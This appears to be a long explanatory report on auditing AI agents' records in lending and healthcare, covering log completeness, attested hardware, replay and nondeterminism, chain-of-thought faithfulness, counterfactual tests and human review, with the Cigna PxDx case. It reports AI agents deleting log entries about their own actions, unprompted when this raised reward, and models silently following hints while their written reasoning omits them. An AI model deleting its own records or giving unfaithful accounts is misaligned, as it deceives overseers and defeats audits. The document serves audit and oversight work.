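Ordinary monitoring software loses some records even when no one tampers with them. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) reports that AI agents have also deleted entries about their own actions when asked to, and without being asked when this raised their reward.

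The simplest safeguard is to number the entries. If entry 4,119 follows entry 4,117, an entry is missing, and Beshane's prototype will not open a log with such a gap. But an event gets a number only when it reaches the recorder, so an action that bypassed the recorder leaves no gap. Deleting the last 50 entries leaves no gap either, unless a witness has a record of the last number.

A single gateway, as in Rhodes and Kang's design, prevents such bypasses as long as nobody else obtains its credentials. Bindschaedler and colleagues say completeness is not a goal of their system, because their recorder can't register an action that bypasses the gateway.

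An auditor can receive an incomplete set of records even when the log itself is complete. *Notarized Agents* (2026) gives the example of an operator who holds twenty matching records and returns ten, each of which passes every cryptographic check. The auditor can avoid this by downloading the whole log and searching it herself, or by having the firm send its records to several independent logs and querying them all.

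The same paper proposes that the party receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it. In the clinic's case, the pharmacy would sign for each renewal. If the clinic then deleted a renewal from its own log, the pharmacy would still have evidence that the request had arrived.

### 10,000 logged changes and 10,012 in the ledger

The best test of completeness is often *reconciliation*, which means matching the log, item by item, against a record the AI system doesn't control. Suppose the lender's log shows that the agent changed 10,000 card limits in November, but the account ledger, which the card system keeps for billing and approving purchases, shows 10,012 changes made by software.

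It would be natural to conclude that 12 changes are missing from the log. The auditor instead matches the two lists by request number, account and amount, and finds 9,994 pairs. That leaves six entries only in the log and 18 only in the ledger:

| Where it appears | Number | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 4 | Logged late on 30 November, took effect on 1 December |
| Log only | 2 | Logged as successful, but the card system had rejected them |
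| Ledger only | 4 | Logged on 31 October, took effect on 1 November |
| Ledger only | 7 | Made by an old overnight job that has nothing to do with the agent |
| Ledger only | 5 | Second executions of requests approved once |
| Ledger only | 2 | Made with the agent's credentials, with no log entry at all |

The eight timing differences are harmless. The overnight job is outside this audit, although someone should ask who approved it. The two rejected requests are false log entries, which no hash could have revealed. The five repeats are the fault the lender risks if it checks requests only at the gateway. The auditor should assume that the last two changes bypassed the gateway until the lender proves otherwise. They are only 0.02% of the changes, but whoever or whatever made them may still have the credentials.

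If both totals had been 10,000, she would still have needed to match the items, because 12 missing entries and 12 false ones would leave the total unchanged.

Reconciliation works only for actions that leave a trace elsewhere. The ledger doesn't show the agent's refused attempts or which customer files it read. In the clinic, an auditor can compare the renewal log with the pharmacies' records of prescriptions received, but those records don't include advice that the agent gave in the chat. The comparison record must also be one that nobody with edit access to the log can change. If the same administrator can change both, a match between them is weak evidence that the log is genuine.

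Sometimes no single record is complete, but comparing two logs can give an estimate of how many actions are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count the marked ones in a second catch. Suppose one log contains 9,000 actions, another contains 8,000, and 7,500 appear in both. The second log then contains five sixths of the actions in the first. If it contains the same share of all actions, there were 9,600. The two logs together contain 9,500 different actions, so about 100 are probably missing from both.

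The calculation assumes that the logs fail independently. If one network outage stopped both, the estimate would be too low. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* tested the method on agent runs and found that two monitoring logs were far too few. The estimated range included the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. A record of the end state, the equivalent of the lender's ledger, made it possible to count the missing actions. The method also estimates only how many actions are missing, so the auditor still wouldn't know which customers were affected.

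### Proving which program ran

Some processors can run a program in protected memory that even the cloud provider's administrators can't read or change. The processor can also *attest* to what is running by signing a hash of the loaded software with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer compares this hash with the hash of the approved version.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that extends this to AI agents. Its attestation covers the platform, the model, the agent's code, the input and the result. A hash of the model would reveal an unannounced update, but only if the provider ran the model on suitable hardware and published the hash for each version.

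An attestation shows which program processed which input. It is still valid if the approved model overlooks a missed payment. Omega's guarantees also do not cover physical attacks on the hardware or *side channels*, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as how long a computation takes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on attested hardware too, though they haven't built this. An auditor could then check that the gateway was running a published version of its code, instead of trusting that the lender hadn't switched off the recording. She would still need to know that the agent had no other way to reach the card system.

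*Cryptographic proofs of computation* aim for a similar result using mathematics instead of special hardware. The lender publishes a short proof that a specific program produced a given output from a given input. The auditor can check the proof without running the program and, in some designs, without seeing the input. Producing the proof usually takes far more computing than running the program, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

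The proof also covers only the statement that engineers encoded in it, so when a vendor offers a "zero-knowledge audit proof", the auditor should ask exactly which statement it proves. An earlier paper on Beshane's system described such proofs as part of the design. For the 2026 version, Beshane removed the proof component as unrelated to the system's decisions, and reported that the released prototype hadn't reproduced the earlier performance claims.

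### What protection costs

The cryptography requires little computation. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proposes giving every record the same size, because a record's length can reveal its content. For example, a very long record may be a medical image. Kao tested the method on synthetic events and works for a company that has applied for patents on parts of it.

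| System | Time | Storage or other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues: chain, tree and signed roots | 48 microseconds per event at the median, against 20 for a plain log; 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more | 512 bytes per event, against 272 |
| Kao: fixed-size signed records | 28 microseconds per event | A few gigabytes per million events |
| Bodea and colleagues: attested hardware | 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent; about 0.2 seconds for each input and output | Agents 7% slower than on ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than in containers |

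The two microsecond figures are far below the 4 milliseconds that Beshane measured for a confirmed write with one request at a time. They probably leave out the wait for the disk, which would then be the largest delay in keeping a reliable log.

Omega can reuse most of its attestations, so the lender wouldn't have to wait the 15.6 seconds again for every customer. But the tests used a small model with 8 billion parameters, and hashing a larger one would take longer. The prototype also lacked one of the planned layers of isolation, which the researchers estimate would add almost no overhead. The slowdown figures exclude the time spent measuring the software.

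### Erasing data from a log nobody can change

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have data about them erased, with some exceptions, such as when a firm is legally required to keep the data. A lender that has written a customer's income into an unalterable log can't comply with an erasure request once that legal requirement ends.

The usual solution is to keep personal details out of the protected log. The lender encrypts them, stores them elsewhere and puts only a hash in the chain. It erases the details by destroying the key, a method called *cryptographic erasure*. The chain remains intact, and an auditor can still prove that a record existed at a certain time, although nobody can read it.

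Cryptographic erasure can fail because of how the keys are managed. In Agent Flight Recorder, the system calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch, and the batch key from a master secret. This lets the lender give an auditor the keys to three events without exposing the rest. But deleting one event's key erases nothing, because the lender can calculate it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the lender must destroy or replace the batch key. If the lender keeps the master secret, it could recalculate the batch key too. Separate random keys would be easier to destroy, and a million of them would take only 32 megabytes. The researchers don't claim that cryptographic erasure satisfies the GDPR. Whether it does may depend on the country and on whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person.

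A hash can also reveal the value it is supposed to hide if there are few possible values. If card limits go up to $10,000 in steps of $100, anyone can hash all 100 possible limits and look for a match. The lender should add a long random number to each value before hashing it, store that number with the encrypted details, and delete both together.

When records reach the end of their retention period, the lender may want to delete whole entries. Crosby and Wallach designed their tree to allow this. The operator can remove old events under an agreed rule and prove to an auditor that it removed no others.

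### Records that outlast their cryptography

A US broker must keep some records for six years, so someone may still have to rely on a December 2026 signature in 2032, when people may know how to forge it.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies say these weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematical principles. Both companies support the US government's call to adopt those standards faster and plan to move their own systems to them by the first half of 2027.

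The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so a lender can't tell from it whether its logs are signed with one of them. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. If a common signature algorithm turned out to be affected, an auditor might not know from what date to distrust it.

The lender can protect old records by renewing their evidence before anyone can forge it. It hashes the whole log, including the old signatures, signs the result with a post-quantum method and deposits it with a witness. If it does this in early 2027, an auditor in 2032 can establish that the log existed in that form in 2027. If it waits until forgery is possible, the new signature will protect a log that someone may already have rewritten. Roots that an independent witness has held since 2026 would remain useful even if the old signatures failed, as long as the hash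 function was still sound and the witness could show when it received them.

Records that the lender tried to erase by destroying only the key are also at risk as encryption weakens, because someone who later breaks the encryption can read the customer's details. The lender should therefore delete the encrypted file too, including the copies in its backups.

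## Whether the record shows why the decision was made

A complete and unaltered log shows that the credit card agent proposed a limit of $6,500, but not why it chose that figure over $5,500. If the lender adds a field for the agent's reason, the November entry might read "stable income, low use of existing credit". An auditor has to decide what she wants to establish before relying on that reason.

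To *reproduce* the decision, she runs the same system on the stored inputs and sees whether it proposes $6,500 again. To *explain* it, she finds out which inputs affected the result. To *justify* it, she checks whether the facts on file supported a $6,500 limit under the rules in force at the time.

A decision can pass one of these tests and fail another. If an agent added $2,500 to every limit regardless of the account, its decisions would be easy to reproduce but hard to justify. An agent might also propose $6,500 only because the customer mentioned that number in the chat. If the account's history happens to support that amount, the increase is justified, but the reason in the log is false.

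### What a replay needs

Reproducing a decision from stored inputs is called *replay*. For the credit card agent, the lender would have to store the following:

| What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact input, including the whole chat | The live account has changed since November |
| The text of every document the agent retrieved, in order | The same search may now return a newer policy |
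| The agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions | An engineer may have edited a sentence since |
| The version of the model and of the software that runs it | The provider may have replaced either one |
| The settings, such as *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words | The rerun may be more random than the original |
| The details and result of every tool call | The agent would read today's data |

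Logs of these items can be wrong as well as incomplete. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed stored runs whose logs listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests hadn't specified a temperature. The software also entered a default decision whenever it couldn't find one in the model's text, and the logs don't show which decisions were defaults. A lender should therefore record the settings it sent and the model's raw text, along with any decision the software extracted from that text.

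The auditor also has to choose between live and stored tool results for the rerun. With live results, a different outcome may come from the agent or from new data. Stored results rule out new data as the cause, but the agent may make a tool call that it didn't make the first time, which will have no stored result. Khatchadourian recommends setting a rule for such calls in advance.

An auditor needs to know how the files in a record fit together, as well as having all of them. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 records of AI agents developing trading strategies. When the files were linked and arranged by stage of work, a language model acting as auditor found all the evidence it was asked for, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. When the same files were in no particular arrangement, it found 43.2% of the evidence, and no decision could be replayed. The replay reused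 the saved proposal from the system's "Judge" component, so it repeated the checks around that judgement but not the judgement itself.

Even a good record of steps only partly explains a decision. Nian and colleagues note that logs usually record what each step did but not what it relied on. An auditor can see that the agent read the account history and then the chat, but she has to infer which of them led to the $6,500 figure.

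### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable one, so identical requests should produce identical text, but in practice they often don't.

Rounding is part of the cause. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

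Other customers' traffic can also change a model's output. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one ranks first, and all the later text builds on that choice.

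Thinking Machines Lab sent a model with 235 billion parameters the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

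Hardware can also affect a model's output. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a small reasoning model with different batch sizes and different numbers and types of chips, again choosing the most probable token every time. The model's accuracy varied by up to 9%.

A lender that runs its own model can switch this variation off. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. The lender has to switch this mode on before making the decisions. If the original decision was made in the ordinary mode, rerunning it in the deterministic mode will give the same answer every time, but that answer may differ from the original. A lender that uses a model on a provider's servers depends on the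 provider to offer such a mode.

### How often financial agents repeat themselves

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models 480 times on financial tasks such as answering questions from company filings and writing database queries. At temperature zero, two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical output every time. A model with 120 billion parameters gave identical output in only 12.5% of runs. The researchers concluded that the large model was unsuitable for regulated work.

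That conclusion goes further than the evidence. With only 16 runs per condition, the true rate for the large model could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%, and it was the only model of its size tested. Thinking Machines Lab got identical answers from a model almost twice as large, which suggests that the serving software matters more than size. The researchers also counted any change in wording as a failure, even though two differently worded letters can state the same decision.

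Khatchadourian's later work compares decisions and actions separately, using 2,957 runs on invented compliance alerts and data errors. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, handled each data error three times. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, a trade recorded with a negative price, it chose "quarantine" every time but called the tool for escalating to a person only once. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference in actions. In some compliance cases, another model used the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions.

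The number of reruns also affects the result. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns its usual answer 90% of the time. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time. A vendor that advertises "100% repeatable in testing" should therefore say how many times it ran each case.

A replay of the November decision may return $6,200 instead of the original $6,500 even if nobody has tampered with the log, so the auditor should run it perhaps 20 times and see whether $6,500 is among the usual results. If the agent proposes $6,500 in half the runs and $5,000 in the other half, chance played a large part in the original limit, and no written reason can fully explain it.

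### When the supplier has retired the model

Providers of rented models regularly withdraw old versions, but US lenders generally have to keep the records of a consumer's credit application for 25 months after telling the applicant the outcome. In late 2028, an auditor could therefore have every input to a November 2026 decision but no access to the model that processed them. Even with proof that the model was M-0926, the auditor couldn't test it, and testing its successor would show only how the successor behaves.

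*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unannounced update to a hosted model causes the same problem. A researcher also faced this problem when his results for the model DeepSeek-R1 were very different from those of an earlier study. He could not rule out that the hosted model had changed in between.

The most reliable way for a lender to keep a model available for testing is to use one whose files it can download, and to archive those files with the serving software. A lender that rents a model should negotiate access to it for as long as it must keep its records. If it can't get that access, it should test a sample of decisions before the vendor retires the model and store the results, because nobody can run those tests afterwards.

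### Does the written reason show what moved the model?

With no replay available, an auditor may fall back on the reason field. She would be relying on an argument like this:

1. The log states a reason for the decision.
2. The stated reason is what moved the model.
3. Therefore the decision rested on that reason.

The log establishes the first step. The second is a claim about cause. To test this kind of claim, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch. They then check whether the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions the hint.

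Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this design in 2025 with six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's data, and a claim that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor shouldn't treat detail in an explanation as a sign that it is accurate.

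Young repeated the test on 12 downloadable models and found 10,276 answers that had switched to a hinted wrong answer. A judge model decided that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The acknowledgment rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that appealed to consistency, such as a statement that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation. A credit agent that reads its own earlier decisions in an account's notes receives a similar hint.

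The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. A second method of classifying the same answers raised his overall rate to 82.6%. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, the second method gave 97.3%, while the judge model gave 53.9%. An auditor therefore can't apply a rate from one of these studies to her own system. But under either method, every model sometimes used a hint without acknowledging it.

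A reason field filled from the model's final answer will often leave out what the reasoning contained. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, the figures were 93% and zero. The lender should therefore store the reasoning too, though some providers supply only a summary of it.

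#### Tests on newer models

In most of these tests the hint is part of the question, but a bank's agent gets much of its information from tool calls. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models questions that invite an opinion and revealed the user's views either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They checked whether the models' reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views.

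All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the material came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, even when the wording was identical. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated them. Instructing the models to say how each source had shaped the answer narrowed the gap between messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed because the models disclosed the influence of the user's message less often.

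The questions concerned politics and ethics, so the results may not carry over directly to credit or medicine. But a similar situation is common in clinics, where an agent that renews prescriptions reads charts full of other people's opinions. If a nurse's note says the patient hates coming in for appointments, the agent might renew the tablets partly for that reason and record only "blood pressure stable" as its reason.

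Gema and colleagues also had a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the records and score how far each answer had been tailored. It would score a tailored answer higher than an untailored one about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For material that came from tools, showing it the reasoning as well as the answer made no detectable difference.

A model's written reasoning is a better record of why it chose an answer when the model has to work something out. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with simple hints and with hints that required a calculation. One of the harder hints gave the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. All the models silently followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, by 3 to 38 percentage points. With the harder hints,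 the excess was at most 5 points, and models that used the hint wrote out the calculation.

Written reasoning may therefore be better evidence for a long affordability calculation than for a decision that could depend on one fact, such as the customer's address. As models improve, they also need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks. Most of the models needed to write out their steps to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not.

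#### An objection to hint tests

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* argues that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A model's calculation involves a vast number of small influences, so any short text has to leave most of them out. When the researchers gave models more room to write, the models mentioned the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the text never mentions it.

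A model's written reasoning can be incomplete without being a lie. That distinction is of limited help to an auditor, because an incomplete account can still omit the one factor that decided the case. The model may also write its reasoning too late for it to have caused the decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

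So the second step of the argument fails as a general rule, though written reasoning still has some value as evidence. If the agent's reasoning mentions a factor the lender has forbidden, the auditor has a strong lead, but she can't conclude from its absence that the factor played no part. Ren and colleagues rank an agent's own explanation as the weakest kind of evidence, equivalent to what managers tell an auditor about their own work. The studies they reviewed recorded such explanations most often and reruns on identical inputs least often.

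### Scores for each input

The statistical model that estimates what a customer can afford produces no written reasoning. Lenders commonly explain such models with *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the result. SHAP, a popular family of these methods, is based on game theory. It starts with a comparison customer, changes the inputs to the real customer's values one at a time, and averages each input's effect over every possible order.

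Suppose a model refuses customers who use more than 80% of their existing credit and have taken out a loan in the past three months. It refuses a customer who uses 92% and took out a loan last month. SHAP can start from a comparison customer to whom neither condition applies and change the two inputs, one at a time, to match the refused customer's. In either order, the first change has no effect and the second causes the refusal, so SHAP gives each input half of the responsibility.

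Another kind of method measures how much the result changes when each input changes very slightly. Moving from 92% to 91% doesn't change the result, and neither does making the loan a day older, so both inputs score zero. Both methods' calculations are correct, but they measure different things.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports that leading attribution methods often disagree on real models too, and that the people who use them tend to settle the conflict with rules of thumb. A lender could therefore choose whichever method gives the most convenient explanation. To prevent this, it should fix the method and the comparison customer in advance and record both with every decision.

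### The reasons a US lender must give

In US consumer lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to say that the applicant can ask for them. The duty also covers someone who applies for a higher limit and doesn't get it, so it applies to the credit card agent. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards.

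The official commentary on the regulation says that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered. It doesn't require any one method of choosing them. For scoring systems it suggests finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average, and it accepts either of two averages. Here is an invented applicant, with points for each factor:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who only just passed | Average of all applicants |
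|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 | 40 |
| Use of existing credit | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 35 | 38 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is in credit history (25 points) when compared with people who only just passed, but in the use of existing credit (35 points) when compared with all applicants. The lender could properly give either as the main reason, so even a simple scoring system doesn't always have a single "true" main reason for a decision.

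The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued two circulars on how the duty applies to AI. Circular 2022-03 said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex to understand. Circular 2023-03 said that a lender can't pick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if it isn't the actual reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of both circulars before citing either. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

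An agent's written reason is a risky source for the notices that tell customers why they were refused a loan. If the agent writes "debt payments too high" but something else caused the refusal, the lender may unknowingly send the customer a false reason. The customer might then spend a year paying off debt and be refused again.

The lender avoids this problem when ordinary code makes the decision. If the monitor blocks an increase because of a missed payment, the missed payment is the reason, and anyone can confirm it by reading the rule. Young describes a related method, Faithful CoT, in which a language model turns a question into a short program and the program calculates the answer. The program shows how it calculated the answer, but not why the model wrote that program. The method doesn't work for questions that nobody can turn into code, such as whether a chat shows signs of financial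 difficulty.

### Changing one field and running it again

A stronger test of a stated reason is to change the fact it refers to and see whether the decision changes. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical trading agent that reads a false headline saying Nvidia's shares have been upgraded and buys the shares four days later. The reviewer reruns the decision with and without the headline. If the agent buys either way, the headline wasn't needed for the decision, even if the agent gave it as the reason.

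Suppose a customer asks the lender to raise her limit from $4,000 to $6,500. She earns $3,600 a month and pays $1,000 a month on other debts, so she passes the mandate's affordability test at 33.2%. The agent refuses anyway and writes "existing debt payments too high". The auditor runs the case 20 times as it stood, then 20 times with each of three changes:

| Change to the stored input | Refusals in 20 runs |
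|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Other debt payments cut from $1,000 to $600 | 17 |
| Income raised from $3,600 to $4,600 | 16 |
| Time at current address raised from 4 months to 4 years | 3 |

Cutting the debt payments made almost no difference, so the stated reason failed the test. Changing the time at the address made a large difference. A gap as wide as that between 18 and 3 would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 such comparisons.

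The repeated runs are essential. If the agent refuses this customer 90% of the time, two runs on identical input will disagree 18% of the time. An auditor who ran the case once before a change and once after it would often mistake this random variation for an effect of the change.

This kind of test can reveal influences that nobody would think to record. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which Glasserman and Lin removed company names from news headlines before asking GPT-3.5 to judge them. Trading on the judgements of anonymous headlines earned better returns, because the model's prior knowledge of a company had been interfering with its judgements. In another study, a rival changed how market data was presented without changing the numbers, and an agent's prices still shifted.

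However, the test has several limits:

- **Two sufficient reasons can hide each other.** If a customer has missed a payment and also asks for a limit above $10,000, either fact is enough for a refusal. Changing one of them changes nothing, so a one-field test would wrongly clear both. The auditor has to test combinations, and 40 fields have 780 pairs.
- **The size of the change matters.** Cutting the debt payments to $600 had no clear effect, but cutting them to zero might.
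- **The changed case may make no sense.** If the auditor raises the income but leaves the old payslip in the file, the agent may react to the mismatch.
- **Other fields may carry the same information.** Ren and colleagues cite research in which models worked out hidden company names and dates from small clues. Deleting a customer's address may achieve little if the chat mentions her town.
- **A long task has many places to make a change.** In one benchmark of failed tasks involving several agents, which Ren and colleagues also cite, the best method identified the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

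The number of runs also limits how much a lender can test. Testing 40 fields 20 times each takes 800 runs for one decision, or 48,000 for a sample of 60 decisions. A lender could reasonably save the full test for complaints and a small sample of refusals, and otherwise change only the one or two facts the agent gave as its reason.

Even a clear result shows only what the decision depended on. If the refusal depended on the applicant having lived at an address for four months, the lender still has to decide whether that is an acceptable reason to refuse credit. Comparing how the agent treats different groups of customers requires other tests.

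### People also make up reasons afterwards

Requiring an AI system's record to show why it made a decision may seem unfair, since a loan officer's stated reasons can be just as unreliable. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair by almost four to one. None of the shoppers mentioned the pair's position when they explained their choice.

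An AI agent's explanation of a decision may not show why the decision was made. An employee's note explaining an approval has the same weakness, whether or not the employee reviewed the case. Auditors don't rely on a manager's word alone, and they shouldn't rely on an agent's explanation alone either.

An agent can judge the same customer 20 times in an afternoon, with one fact changed each time and no memory of its earlier decisions. A loan officer can't do this, so a lender has less excuse for relying on an agent's explanation alone. The hidden preferences of 50 loan officers differ and partly cancel out, but if one agent handles every request, an unstated preference for customers who have lived at one address for years will affect every decision.

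## Whether a person really reviewed the decision

The log entry for the $6,500 limit reads "J. Ortiz, approved 14:21:05 UTC". It is direct evidence that someone using Ortiz's login clicked a button. The entry alone does not establish that Ortiz looked at the customer's file or exercised independent judgement, meaning that Ortiz formed a view of the case and would have refused the increase if that view had differed from the agent's.

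Each of these facts can be true without the next. Ortiz could click without opening the file, or could read every page and then approve on the assumption that the agent had already accounted for everything in it.

### What EU law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output in any particular case and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose people with the competence, training and authority for the job.

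The Act requires conditions in which a person can exercise judgement. A click doesn't satisfy this duty, and neither does a look by someone who has no power to refuse. But the Act doesn't generally require a person to judge each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. A lender could let its agent make small increases with no approver and still comply, provided that staff could monitor the agent and step in.

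An auditor will find the clause on automation bias especially hard to test. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, and that a reviewer can be aware of it and still have it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle such requirements. A training certificate shows that Ortiz was taught about automation bias, but it is poor evidence of how Ortiz works at the end of a shift.

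The GDPR already sets a stricter test for some individual decisions. It restricts those that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a firm can't avoid the restriction by adding a token human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

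### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the US news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers. Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. According to former employees, claims that didn't match went to the company's medical directors, doctors who signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. PxDx is much simpler than an AI agent, but the doctors' signatures raise the same problem as Ortiz's approval.

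Records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in 10 seconds.

ProPublica doesn't explain how Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds, but the case counts also suggest very short reviews. One medical director handled 121,000 PxDx cases in January and February. If that doctor had done nothing else for eight hours a day over about 40 working days, each case would have received less than 10 seconds on average. The counts came from a monthly scorecard that showed medical directors how many cases they had cleared, and former Cigna doctors said the counted cases were all denials.

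In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. The denial letter, signed by a medical director, described the test as not medically necessary, though it had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would almost certainly have required a test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the blood test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of successful appeals would have been weak evidence of careful review.

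Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it disputed that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said a denial affected only payment, because the patient had already received the care. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, Cigna added that only a small subset of services went through PxDx.

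Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its motion to dismiss the case, Cigna (2024) described PxDx as a check on whether a patient's plan covered a treatment. In its later answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

The patients' plans promised that a medical director would make that determination. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors used the system. The judge disagreed in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language, and that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.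 A judge has to accept the patients' allegations as true at this stage, so he interpreted the promise but did not decide what the doctors actually did.

The same order dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The remaining dispute is about how Cigna reviewed their insurance claims, and the patients could win it without proving that any test was medically necessary.

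Cigna's records also helped its defence. A company doctor declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that Cigna had no such letters for three of the six plaintiffs. Those three offered no evidence to the contrary, so the judge found that PxDx hadn't processed their claims. A missing letter would be weak evidence, though, if the system sometimes failed to produce one.

A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another plaintiff from the case in August, leaving two. Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the patients to ask to represent a wider class, and the trial date was 30 November 2027. A parallel suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

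### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth, another large insurer, in November 2023 over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the estimates in place of doctors' judgement to end coverage, and that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides care planning and doesn't make coverage decisions.

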